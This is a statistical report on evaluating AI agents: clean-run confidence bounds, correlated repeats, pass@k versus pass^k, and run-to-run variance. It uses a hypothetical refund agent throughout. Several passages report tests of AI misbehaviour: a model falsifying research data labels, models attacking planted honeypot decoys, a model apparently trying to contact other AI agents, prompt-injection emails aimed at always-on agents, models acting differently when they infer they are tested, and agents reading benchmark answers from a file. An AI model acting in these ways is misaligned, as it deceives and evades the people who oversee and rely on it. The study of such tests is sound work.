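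A developer's short track record provides only a weak prior, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If a development method has produced n successful systems out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next system will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes this is 86%. Even that figure assumes the next system is similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure similarity between software projects.

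### Failures too rare for testing alone

By the rule of three, a company that wants to show that a failure happens less than once in a given period needs about three such periods of work without that failure. Suppose the company also wants to show that the refund agent sends a large sum to a stranger at most once a year. The agent handles 3.65 million tasks a year, so the company would need nearly 11 million runs without that error.

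Engineers met this problem in aircraft software long before AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A single copy that just meets this standard would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years. Fixing faults as they are found doesn't solve the problem, because the last faults to be removed are so rare that each would take many thousands of years to appear.

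Littlewood and Strigini predict that if a system has run for some time without failure, and nothing else is known about it, it has an even chance of failing before it has run for as long again. Under the uniform prior, the refund agent has an even chance of a failure in its first 201 live tasks, or about half an hour of work. Its chance of completing a day's 10,000 tasks without a failure is 2%.

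*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the formula behind the table of clean runs above to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would take only a few million miles without one.

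The obstacle in all three studies is how long testing takes, and it is less severe for software that can run faster than its real workload. Butler and Finelli noted this exception. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing becomes 16 days. They considered the exception irrelevant to flight control, where inputs arrive many times a second, but it applies to a refund agent that developers can copy and run on simulated customers at any hour.

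In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought the main doubt was now whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers could be trusted. Eleven million simulated refunds would be little help if one grading error in a million hid the failure the company was looking for. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, although others had often cited them as setting one. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing somebody will pay for.

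Some engineers had concluded from their argument that nobody should demand failure probabilities for software. Others had used it to defend certification rules that required good development practices without proof of the resulting failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both conclusions, because nobody could establish which practices work better without estimating failure rates.

### Conservative Bayesian methods

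If testing alone cannot support a claim, other evidence is needed, such as engineers' thorough checks of a simple backup system. A Bayesian prior can include such evidence, but only if somebody expresses it as a complete probability distribution over failure rates, which brings in hidden assumptions like those in the contrast-agent example. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor only needs to state what she can defend, for instance that she is 90% confident the failure rate is at most 0.1%. She then calculates the result using the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

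Suppose the refund company wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 1%. For a clean record, the least favourable prior consistent with its 90% belief is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is just above 1%. The odds in favour of the lower rate start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, which takes 83 clean runs. If the company starts out only 50% confident in the 0.1% figure, it needs 326 clean runs, and if it starts out 10% confident, it needs 569. The 200 runs it already has would be enough if it could justify a prior confidence of at least 76%. These figures assume that the runs are independent.

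Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's question. An assessor who is already 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as they are. An assessor who starts only 10% confident needs 476 million. The 69 million miles raise confidence only from 90% to 95%, so other evidence has to justify the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from backup systems simple enough to verify by conventional means.

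The method also cannot support a claim stronger than the one in the prior, however many miles the car drives without a failure, so the assessor in this example could never conclude that the car is a thousand times safer than a human driver. Suppose the car has completed its 69 million miles and the company then releases a new version, which the assessor is 80% confident is no less safe. The new version needs another 170 million miles, more than the first one did, because the assessor now has only that comparison, not the earlier strong belief about the car itself. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version needs 19 million.

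A conservative assumption about one quantity can also make an estimate of another too optimistic, as it did for the newborn's test. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) therefore derives separate worst-case results for the probability that software will run without failure in future. Missing detail can also lead to optimism. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can intervene when a self-driving car is about to do something unsafe. If the records show that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or intervened needlessly, even a deliberately cautious analysis can overstate its reliability. A grader that marks every kind of mistake as "fail" discards the same sort of detail.

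Salako and Muhammad also mention two approaches from earlier research. Importance sampling speeds up testing by presenting rare, dangerous situations more often than they occur in practice and then correcting for the difference, which requires a good estimate of how often they do occur. Staged deployment limits risk by starting with little exposure and increasing it as safe operation supports stronger predictions. The refund agent could start with 20 tasks. Under the uniform prior, it has a 91% chance of completing them without a failure, but any failure would affect a real customer.

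## Counting the independent scenarios behind the runs

The refund agent's upper limit of 1.49% assumes 200 independent runs, but the developer wrote only 40 scenarios and ran each one five times. Suppose the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario. It then passes the broken lamp five times or fails it five times, and the last four runs add nothing to the first. The test has produced 40 observations, and the upper limit on the failure rate p is

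1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%

If failures are instead random and equally likely in every scenario, all 200 runs count, and the limit is 1.49%. The same 200 passes are therefore compatible with up to 149 failed tasks a day or up to about 720, depending on how similar the runs within a scenario are.

Some published tests have many runs but very few scenarios. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, ran the model 20,000 times on one simulated research task, with prompts explaining the harm that inaccurate data would do. The model never falsified a data label, so the upper limit on its falsification rate for that task is 0.015%. But the 20,000 runs cover only one research task, and with a sample of one, the formula gives an upper limit of 95% for research tasks in general.

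### Correlation and effective sample size

Most agents fall somewhere between these extremes. The *intra-scenario correlation*, r, measures how strongly the results of runs on the same scenario resemble each other, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If one run of a scenario has failed, the chance that another run of it will also fail is

p + r(1 − p)

With a failure rate of 1% and an r of 0.5, a scenario that has failed once has a 50.5% chance of failing on another run, compared with 1% for a new scenario.

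Correlation makes the observed success rate less precise. With m runs per scenario, its variance is larger than it would be for the same number of independent runs by a factor known as the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The *effective sample size* is the number of runs divided by the design effect. For the refund agent at r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the average of the 200 runs is about as precise as the average of 67 independent runs.

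Repeating the same scenarios soon adds little information. If the developer runs each of the 40 scenarios m times, the effective sample size is 40m / (1 + (m − 1)r), which approaches 40/r as m grows. At r = 0.5, the limit is 80, so however many times the developer repeats the 40 scenarios, the estimate of the average will be no more precise than one from running 80 scenarios once each.

### The upper limit for a clean record

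Putting 67 into the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 4.4%. This is only a rough guide, because the effective sample size describes the precision of an average, while the upper limit depends on the chance that every run passes. Calculating that chance requires an assumption about how the failure probability varies between scenarios.

A common choice is the *beta-binomial* model. It assumes that each scenario has its own failure probability, drawn from a Beta distribution with mean p and a spread determined by r, and that runs are independent once the scenario is fixed. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) notes that AI researchers already use the model to describe benchmark results that vary more than independent runs would.

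At r = 0.5, the calculation is short. The first run on a scenario fails with probability p. A pass is some evidence that the agent can handle this scenario, so the chance that the second run fails drops to p/2. After two passes it is p/3, and so on. The chance that all five runs pass is

(1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3)(1 − p/4)(1 − p/5)

The scenarios are independent, so the chance of a clean record is this product raised to the 40th power. That chance is 5% when p is 3.2%, so 3.2% is the upper limit on p. For other values of r, the chance of a failure after j passes in a row on the same scenario is p(1 − r) / (1 + (j − 1)r), and the rest of the calculation is the same.

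When p is small, five clean runs on one scenario count as about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28 independent clean runs, so the 40 scenarios together count as about 91. The effective sample size of 67 gives a higher upper limit on p because it counts each scenario as only 1.67 runs.

| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size | Limit from effective sample size | Beta-binomial limit |
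|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 1.49% | 1.49% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 100 | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 67 | 4.4% | 3.2% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 50 | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 5 | 40 | 7.2% | 7.2% |

The beta-binomial figures depend on the shape of the curve as well as on r. At r = 0.5 and a low failure rate, the Beta curve puts most scenarios very close to zero and spreads the rest across the whole range. If the agent instead never fails on most scenarios and fails about half the time on the others, the correlation is still 0.5, but the upper limit is 3.8%. A committee that believes r is about 0.5 should therefore take the limit to be between 3% and 4%, well above the 1% that the gate allows.

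### Finding a value for r

The correlation between runs of the same scenario, r, can't be estimated from a record with no failures, because the estimate depends on whether failures cluster in the same scenarios. The company has to get the value from another source or assume one.

Failures in earlier builds of the agent can help estimate r. Suppose last month's version failed 10 of the 200 runs. If two scenarios failed all five times, r was 1. If ten scenarios failed once each, r was about 0. If four scenarios failed four, three, two and one times, r was a little under 0.5. The estimate is rough because so few scenarios failed, and the developer has presumably fixed those failures since. Failures that happen every time are the easiest to reproduce and fix, so the remaining ones may well be more erratic, with a lower r.

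Published measurements can serve as a check. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports results from agents that were mostly run 64 times on each question. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents. The lowest value came from an agent that answered 6.6% of the hardest GAIA questions correctly. With a newer model, the agent answered 44.2% correctly and the correlation rose to 0.63.

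These agents failed far more often than the refund agent plausibly could, so its rare failures may cluster differently. An r of 0.5 is only a reasonable guess. A company with no evidence about r can use 1, which gives the 7.2% limit. It should not use the confidence interval formula in the same paper by Mustahsan and colleagues, because it divides by the total number of runs as if r were 0.

### The test's own scenarios and the tasks they stand for

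The 1.49% limit is correct for a narrower claim about the agent's average failure rate on these 40 scenarios alone. Repeated runs on a fixed scenario are independent, and for any given average, a clean record is most likely when all 40 scenarios have the same failure probability. So if the average were above 1.49%, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time, however much the scenarios differed. Running each scenario 50 times without a failure would lower the limit to 0.15%.

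In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The report explicitly distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a system's performance on the questions in the test, from *generalised accuracy*, its performance on the larger population of similar questions. The refund company needs to know generalised accuracy, because its gate concerns tasks that customers have not brought yet.

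Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy need different intervals. A common method bases the interval on the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, explains that this gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's questions are fixed and their selection adds no uncertainty. It also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

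More runs per question narrow both intervals, but only the benchmark interval can shrink to nothing. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows why by splitting the variance of an average score over n questions, each answered K times:

variance = (variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / n

Raising K, the number of answers per question, reduces only the variance within questions. Reducing the variance between questions requires adding more questions. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. Answering each question twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, and answering it six times cuts it by five-ninths. Unlimited answers would cut it by two-thirds. The correlation between answers to the same question is 1/3 in this example, so repeats can at most triple the effective sample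 size.

Miller advises against making results more stable by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. In one of his examples, removing the randomness means the model always gets a question right or always gets it wrong, where before it was right some of the time. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the refund company did this, r would rise towards 1, the repeats would add almost no information, and the tested agent would no longer be the one that customers will use.

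#### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a *generalised linear mixed model*, a standard method in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form, the model describes the chance of a pass on question i as

log(chance of a pass / chance of a failure) = a + uᵢ

where a is the system's general ability and uᵢ is how easy question i is. The values of uᵢ follow a bell curve around zero. Software estimates a and the width of the curve from the results, and averaging the chance of a pass over the whole curve gives the generalised accuracy.

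The method assumes that question difficulty follows such a curve, that the questions resemble a random sample from the population, and that repeated runs on one question are independent. Making these assumptions usually gives narrower intervals, and evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the results. Keller and colleagues tested the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and NIST says its estimates were similar to those from simple averages when the method's assumptions suited the data.

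The method also separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question, which a pass rate can't do. NIST compares two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. One is solving word problems about small tables, and the other is judging whether arguments are logically valid. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each, so a dashboard would show the same score for both. On the table task, results varied less between runs of the same question but more from one question to another. Repeated runs are therefore more highly correlated on that task, and each repeat adds less information.

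None of this helps when every run passes, because the best-fitting value of a is then infinite and any width of the difficulty curve fits equally well. A Bayesian version can still produce an interval, but its width depends heavily on the priors.

#### Clustered standard errors

Miller had earlier proposed a simpler correction, which Anthropic also recommends in its guidance on evaluations. It adds a term to the square of the ordinary standard error:

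SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the total number of results, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different results i and j from the same group. If results in a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

The correction can be large. MGSM has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, for 2,500 questions in all. With one of Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. That implies a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the ratio was 3.05.

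Miller's method relies on having many groups. When every run passes, its interval has zero width, as the Wald interval does. With some failures but few groups, the interval can still be too narrow. Anglin simulated texts grouped by author and found that accurate intervals needed two corrections, one for the effective sample size and one for the degrees of freedom. The second widens the interval when there are few groups. With ten groups, for example, the usual version multiplies the standard error by 2.26 instead of 1.96.

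### Finding the right unit in published results

Scenarios can resemble each other too, especially when software generates them from templates. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can recommend the right repair when a sensor rule detects a fault in a building's equipment. Of its questions, 5,180 come from only 118 rules, or about 44 per rule. The paper reports an average correlation of 0.896 between questions from the same rule and a design effect of about 40. This gives an effective sample size of about 130, meaning that the 5,180 questions provide about as much information as 130 independent ones.

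Other results from De Silva and colleagues suggest a lower correlation. A correlation near 0.9 would mean that a model usually got all the questions from a rule right or all of them wrong, but this happened in only 7.3% of cases. They also computed intervals directly from the average score on each rule, and these were 3.2 times as wide as the question-level intervals. The design effect is the square of that ratio, or about 10, so the effective sample size is about 500 and the number of questions still exaggerates the evidence about tenfold. When each rule counted equally, the leading model scored 75.9%, and its interval of 72.0% to 79.7% included the scores of the next three models.

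The refund company should therefore ask how its developer wrote the 40 scenarios. If the developer wrote five variations on each of eight basic situations, and the agent always treats the variations of a situation alike, the test has only eight independent observations, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 31%.

In the worst case, all the results in a test are correlated. Kaur's calculations assume approximately independent trials, but Kaur also considers a model that infers it is being tested and adopts a single strategy in response. Adding prompts then reveals more about that strategy, but it can't provide more information about the model's safety than the strategy itself does.

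#### Claude 2 and GPT-6 Astra

Reports are easier to interpret when they count prompts separately from responses. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, for example, counted four flagged prompts among 328, with five responses sampled for each prompt. Sampling five responses makes it easier to catch a prompt that only occasionally leads to a flagged response, but the 1,640 responses still cover only 328 prompts.

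The honeypot test, in which GPT-6 Astra never attacked either of two planted decoys, is harder to interpret because OpenAI's description of it doesn't include the number of problems or runs. OpenAI based the test on "a subset of the most difficult problems" from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 55.4% of cases.

OpenAI also writes that GPT-6 Astra arguably tried to contact other AI agents in 0.2% of cases on this test. If that is a share of all the model's runs, there must have been at least about 400 runs. If those 400 runs were on independent problems, the upper limit on the rate of attacks would be 0.75%. If they came from only 20 problems and the model always acted the same way on a given problem, the limit would be 14%.

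The decoys may matter more than the problems. If the model's decision depends entirely on which of the two decoys it finds, the runs amount to just two observations, and the upper limit is 78%. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is still good evidence that the newer model behaves better on this test, but much weaker evidence about how often it would attack other kinds of targets.

OpenAI gives both counts for *dots*, its always-on agents built on GPT-6 Astra. In one test, an AI attacker tried to trick the agent with an email, then kept rewriting the email in response to what the agent did. Across 100 such chains, none of the 2,638 attempts succeeded. In another test, the agent received 166 malicious emails in each of 100 runs, and none of the 16,600 succeeded.

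| Test of dots | Attempts | Limit if attempts are independent | Groups | Limit if each group counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten emails | 2,638 | 0.11% | 100 chains | 3.0% |
| Bulk emails | 16,600 | 0.018% | 100 runs | 3.0% |

The bulk test has six times as many attempts as the other test, but its cautious limit is the same. The true correlation within a run is probably well below 1, since the emails in each run differed. But an internal version of the same attacking system, GPT-Red, wrote the emails in both tests, so even the 100 groups may not be fully independent.

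### Dividing a fixed budget between scenarios and repeats

If scenarios take no effort to write, the best use of a fixed number of runs is to test as many different scenarios as possible. The table shows five ways the refund company could have used its 200 runs, assuming every run passed.

| Design | Effective sample size at r = 0.5 | Beta-binomial limit at r = 0.5 | Limit at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
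| 200 scenarios, 1 run each | 200 | 1.49% | 1.49% |
| 100 scenarios, 2 runs each | 133 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 40 scenarios, 5 runs each | 67 | 3.2% | 7.2% |
| 20 scenarios, 10 runs each | 36 | 5.0% | 13.9% |
| 10 scenarios, 20 runs each | 19 | 8.2% | 25.9% |

Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for ordinary averages. They calculate that splitting 400 runs across 100 tasks, with four runs each, gives a standard error 68% lower than splitting them across 10 tasks, with 40 runs each. Their example assumes five times as much variance between tasks as within them. This corresponds to an r of 0.83, which is higher than any correlation they measured on GAIA or FRAMES, but the reduction would still be 65% at r = 0.5.

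In practice, a new scenario costs more than another run. Somebody has to invent the situation, fill in the order database and decide what the right outcome is. If a new scenario costs c times as much as a run, the number of runs per scenario that gives the most precise average for the money is

m = √( c(1 − r) / r )

With c = 20 and r = 0.5, this is between four and five runs, so the refund company's five repeats may have been sensible, but the company should not have counted them as separate scenarios.

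Suppose a scenario costs $20 and a run costs $1, and the company wants to show that the failure rate is at most 1%. It could run 299 scenarios once each, for $6,279. If r is 0.5 and the beta-binomial model holds, 131 scenarios with five clean runs each would also be enough, for $3,275. But if r is 1, the 131 scenarios support a limit of only 2.3%. The 299 scenarios support the 1% limit whatever r is, because no scenario is repeated. The company therefore needs evidence about r from earlier builds to justify the cheaper test.

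Repeats are also the only way to find failures that a scenario produces occasionally. In the baseline version of Apollo's research task, without the explanation of harm, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Five runs would have had less than a 1% chance of catching it. Repeats also show whether a customer who makes the same request twice would get the same result, which an average over many scenarios can't show. A developer could run an early build several times on each scenario, use the failures to estimate r, and then spend most of the remaining budget on new scenarios.

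New scenarios don't remove every source of correlation either. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied how reliably 22 benchmarks rank AI models. The results depended partly on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and most of the benchmarks it examined in detail had used only two or three scaffolds. Where the scaffold was the main source of uncertainty, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the rankings' reliability by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study compared models rather than estimating failure rates, but a similar problem could affect the refund agent. If one program plays the customer in every scenario and always writes polite, complete messages, 259 more scenarios with that program would still not test the agent on rude or confused customers.

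## Measuring whether the same task succeeds every time

The refund agent's five runs per scenario add little to the estimate of its average failure rate, but unlike single runs, they can show whether it always fails on certain scenarios or sometimes fails on all of them. Suppose another agent passes 80% of a test with one run per scenario. It might always succeed on four-fifths of the scenarios and always fail on the rest, or it might have an 80% chance of success on every scenario. In the first case, the developer can find the scenarios that fail and route those customers to a person. In the second, every customer takes the same risk, and someone whose refund failed could get it by asking again.

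### Three measures of repeated success

*Pass@1* is the probability that a single run of a task succeeds. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k do. If a task passed c of its m runs, the standard estimates are

pass@1 = c / m

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of m. The fraction in pass@k is the share of picks that contain only failures, and the fraction in pass^k is the share that contain only passes. Evaluators compute the estimate for each task and then average over tasks. Since k can't be larger than m, a test with five runs per scenario can't provide an estimate of pass^8.

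The right measure for a product depends on what happens to a failed attempt. A coding tool that tries five fixes and keeps one that passes the project's tests needs a high pass@5, provided that failed attempts waste little time or money. Pass@k also suits tests of misuse, because an attacker with 15 attempts needs only one to work. Pass^k suits an agent whose every action takes effect and whose users expect the same treatment each time, for example when two customers report the same broken lamp. The refund company's 1% gate applies to the average failure rate, which is a matter of pass@1. If the company counted a successful retry as a pass, it would be measuring pass@k instead.

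How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on whether a person checks its work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

The refund agent's observed pass^5 is 100%, because all 40 scenarios passed five times. Each scenario counts as one result (either all five runs passed or they didn't), so the confidence limit requires no assumption about the correlation between runs. With 40 out of 40 scenarios passing, the true pass^5 could be as low as 92.8%. If five customers brought the same problem, the chance that the agent would fail at least one of them could be as high as 7.2%.

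### Eight passes in ten runs

Suppose the developer runs the broken lamp scenario ten times and the agent passes eight. One way to estimate pass^8 is to raise the observed success rate to the eighth power:

0.8⁸ = 16.8%

The standard formula gives a much lower figure:

C(8, 8) / C(10, 8) = 1/45 = 2.2%

The first calculation treats 80% as the agent's true reliability on this scenario and applies that rate to eight new runs. The second uses eight of the ten runs already completed. There are 45 ways to choose them, and only one leaves out both failures.

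The standard formula is *unbiased*, meaning that its estimates would average to the true value if the developer repeated the ten-run test many times. The table shows what would happen if the agent's true reliability on the lamp were exactly 80%, making the true pass^8 16.8%.

| Passes in 10 runs | Chance of this result | Standard formula | Observed rate to the eighth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
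| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| Average over all results | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The standard formula is right on average, but with ten runs of a task it can only give 100%, 20%, 2.2% or 0%. The other method's estimates are too high on average. The standard formula is therefore better for a test with hundreds of tasks, because its errors largely cancel out across tasks, while the other method's bias remains.

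Neither estimate is much use for a single task with ten runs. The Wilson interval for eight passes in ten is 49% to 94%, and raising both ends to the eighth power gives a pass^8 from 0.3% to 63%. With 80 passes in 100 runs, the two estimates nearly agree, at 16.8% and 15.6%, but the interval for pass^8 still runs from 6.5% to 32%.

*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example of eight passes in ten and interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. This treats a very noisy estimate as a known probability. The paper's own test of a customer-support agent, which ran each combination of a task and a simulated customer personality 16 times, has a similar problem. On checking whether a customer was eligible for a refund, pass@1 was between 0.88 and 0.94, while pass^8 was between 0.23 and 0.50. The low and high figures correspond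 to 14 and 15 passes out of 16, so the result of a single run can change pass^8 from 0.23 to 0.50.

Two tasks in that test never failed, so their measured pass^8 was 100%. For a task with m clean runs, the lower limit on pass^k is 0.05^(k/m), so 16 clean runs are compatible with a pass^8 as low as 22%. For the refund agent's five clean runs on the broken lamp, the lower limit on pass^5 is only 5%. The 92.8% limit above was much higher because it applied to the average over 40 scenarios.

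Pass@k has the same weakness. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Don't Pass@k* that it becomes unstable when k is close to the number of runs. They propose replacing it with a Bayesian estimate of the success probability, reported with an interval. They ran 11 models 80 times on each question from four maths contests and measured how many runs each method needed before its ranking of the models settled. On one contest, the Bayesian ranking needed about 27 runs on average, compared with about 49 for pass@k. But their estimate ranks models exactly as average accuracy does, so it improves how pass@1 is reported but can't replace pass^k. For the lamp, a Bayesian estimate of pass^8 with a uniform prior has an average of 17% and an interval of 0.3% to 61%, which is no more precise than the Wilson version.

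### Tasks of unequal difficulty

A common shortcut is to take an agent's average success rate over all tasks and raise that to the power k. This gives the wrong pass^k unless every task is equally hard. Here are three agents with the same pass@1:

| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | Over 99.9% | 16.8% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the rest | 80% | Over 99.9% | 50.8% |
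| 100% on four-fifths of tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The shortcut gives 16.8% for all three. It can only understate pass^k, because tasks that always pass contribute their full share however large k is. The equivalent shortcut for pass@k can only overstate it, because tasks that always fail never contribute anything.

The error can be large in practice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests to check each fix. One agent, the model DeepSWE-preview in the scaffold used to train it, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The shortcut would have given 88% for pass@5 and 0.5% for pass^5. The gap between the measured pass@5 and pass^5 means that on about 37% of tasks, five attempts would produce a mixture of passes and failures.

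The shortcut correctly gives the chance that eight customers all succeed when each brings a different task, drawn at random. That chance is 16.8% for every agent in the table. Pass^8 is the chance that all eight succeed when they bring the same task. A claim about "eight users in a row" therefore needs to specify whether the users have the same task or different ones.

### Why runs of the same task differ

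Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much a benchmark score varies by chance. They tested 12 configurations, combining three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each one ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who ran the test only once could have reported the best score, the worst score or anything in between.

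At the study's median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs would differ by about 1.7 points on average. This is less than the gap between the best and worst of ten runs, but still enough to obscure a small improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

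The spread also gives a rough estimate of the intra-scenario correlation. For the agent with a pass@1 of 34.4%, the standard deviation was 1.5 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between runs of the same task. This matches the correlation guessed for the refund agent, although the coding agent fails far more often.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. At that setting, the software always picks the highest-scoring next token (a word or fragment of a word), so identical inputs should produce identical outputs. But computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how the hardware divides up the work and how many other requests it is processing. When two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and every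 later token then depends on different text.

In one of the study's examples, an agent had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, the agent began describing a plan to search for a particular piece of code in one run and a plan to check the Django source in the other. In the first run, it then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

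Temperature 0 can also make an agent worse. DeepSWE-preview's average score in the other scaffold fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at temperature 0, and the standard deviation was 1.0 point at both. This is another reason to follow Miller's advice against lowering the temperature for a test.

Even removing the rounding differences may not make an agent dependable. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, an April 2026 study of agents that operate a desktop computer, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues ran three small models at temperature 0, using software that keeps other requests from affecting the calculations. Pass^3, the share of tasks completed on all three runs, rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All three models still succeeded less often on three runs in a row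 than on one, presumably because the simulated computer didn't respond identically each time.

Unclear instructions caused some of the inconsistency. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for an agent using GPT-5, and from 61.2% to 67.3% for one using Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took the missing details from the grading scripts, which a company's real customers can't do. But a refund agent could get some of the same benefit by asking customers for missing details, such as which of two lamps arrived broken.

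The coding results come from three open-weight models on one benchmark, and the best model averaged under 64%. These results can't show how much today's commercial coding agents vary. Bjarnason and colleagues also left out agents that summarise their earlier work to save space, as many commercial products do. Summarising could increase or reduce the variation.

### How consistent newer agents are

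Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, examined whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more accurate. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the developer allowed users to set it. For each task with an observed success rate of p̂, they calculated

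outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

and averaged the results over tasks. Five passes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the measure rewards an agent for behaving the same way each time, whether or not it succeeds. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, and the team corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake.

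They found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy had risen substantially. Their overall reliability score averages an agent's consistency, the match between its stated confidence and its results, and its ability to cope with faults, changed data formats and rephrased requests. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public website with the results, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

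Part of that difference comes from how the scores work. The least accurate agent on the tracker has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15, because it fails so consistently. An agent that went from failing every task to passing every task would gain 100 points of accuracy but no outcome consistency. The level of consistency is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the finding that reliability "lags". The most consistent agent on the tracker has an outcome consistency of 0.87, which means it still had mixed results on roughly 14% to 20% of tasks in five runs.

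The tracker's latest additions include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton reports that all the new models were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones and slightly more reliable on τ-bench, but that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The team also blocked several ways in which agents could find the GAIA answers, including a file that contained them. The tracker doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or later models. It uses only one scaffold per benchmark, so a company's own agent could be more or less consistent than these results suggest. The τ-bench results cover only 26 customer-service tasks, so small differences between models there may be due to chance.

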